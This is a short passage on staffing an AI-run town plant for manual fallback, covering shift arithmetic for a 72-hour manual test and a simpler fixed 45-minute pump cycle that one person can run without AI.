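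A plant can lose the staff it needs for manual operation as well as the skill. If running the plant by hand takes four people per shift, three shifts a day need twelve. A plant that has cut its staff to one person per shift because the AI works well would fail the 72-hour test even if all three operators were experts.

The town can make the test easier by falling back to the fixed 45-minute pump cycle instead of running the whole system by hand. The cycle runs without AI, with one person checking the level and adjusting the timing. That person needs far less skill than a full manual operator, and the town can practice the switch on any weekday.
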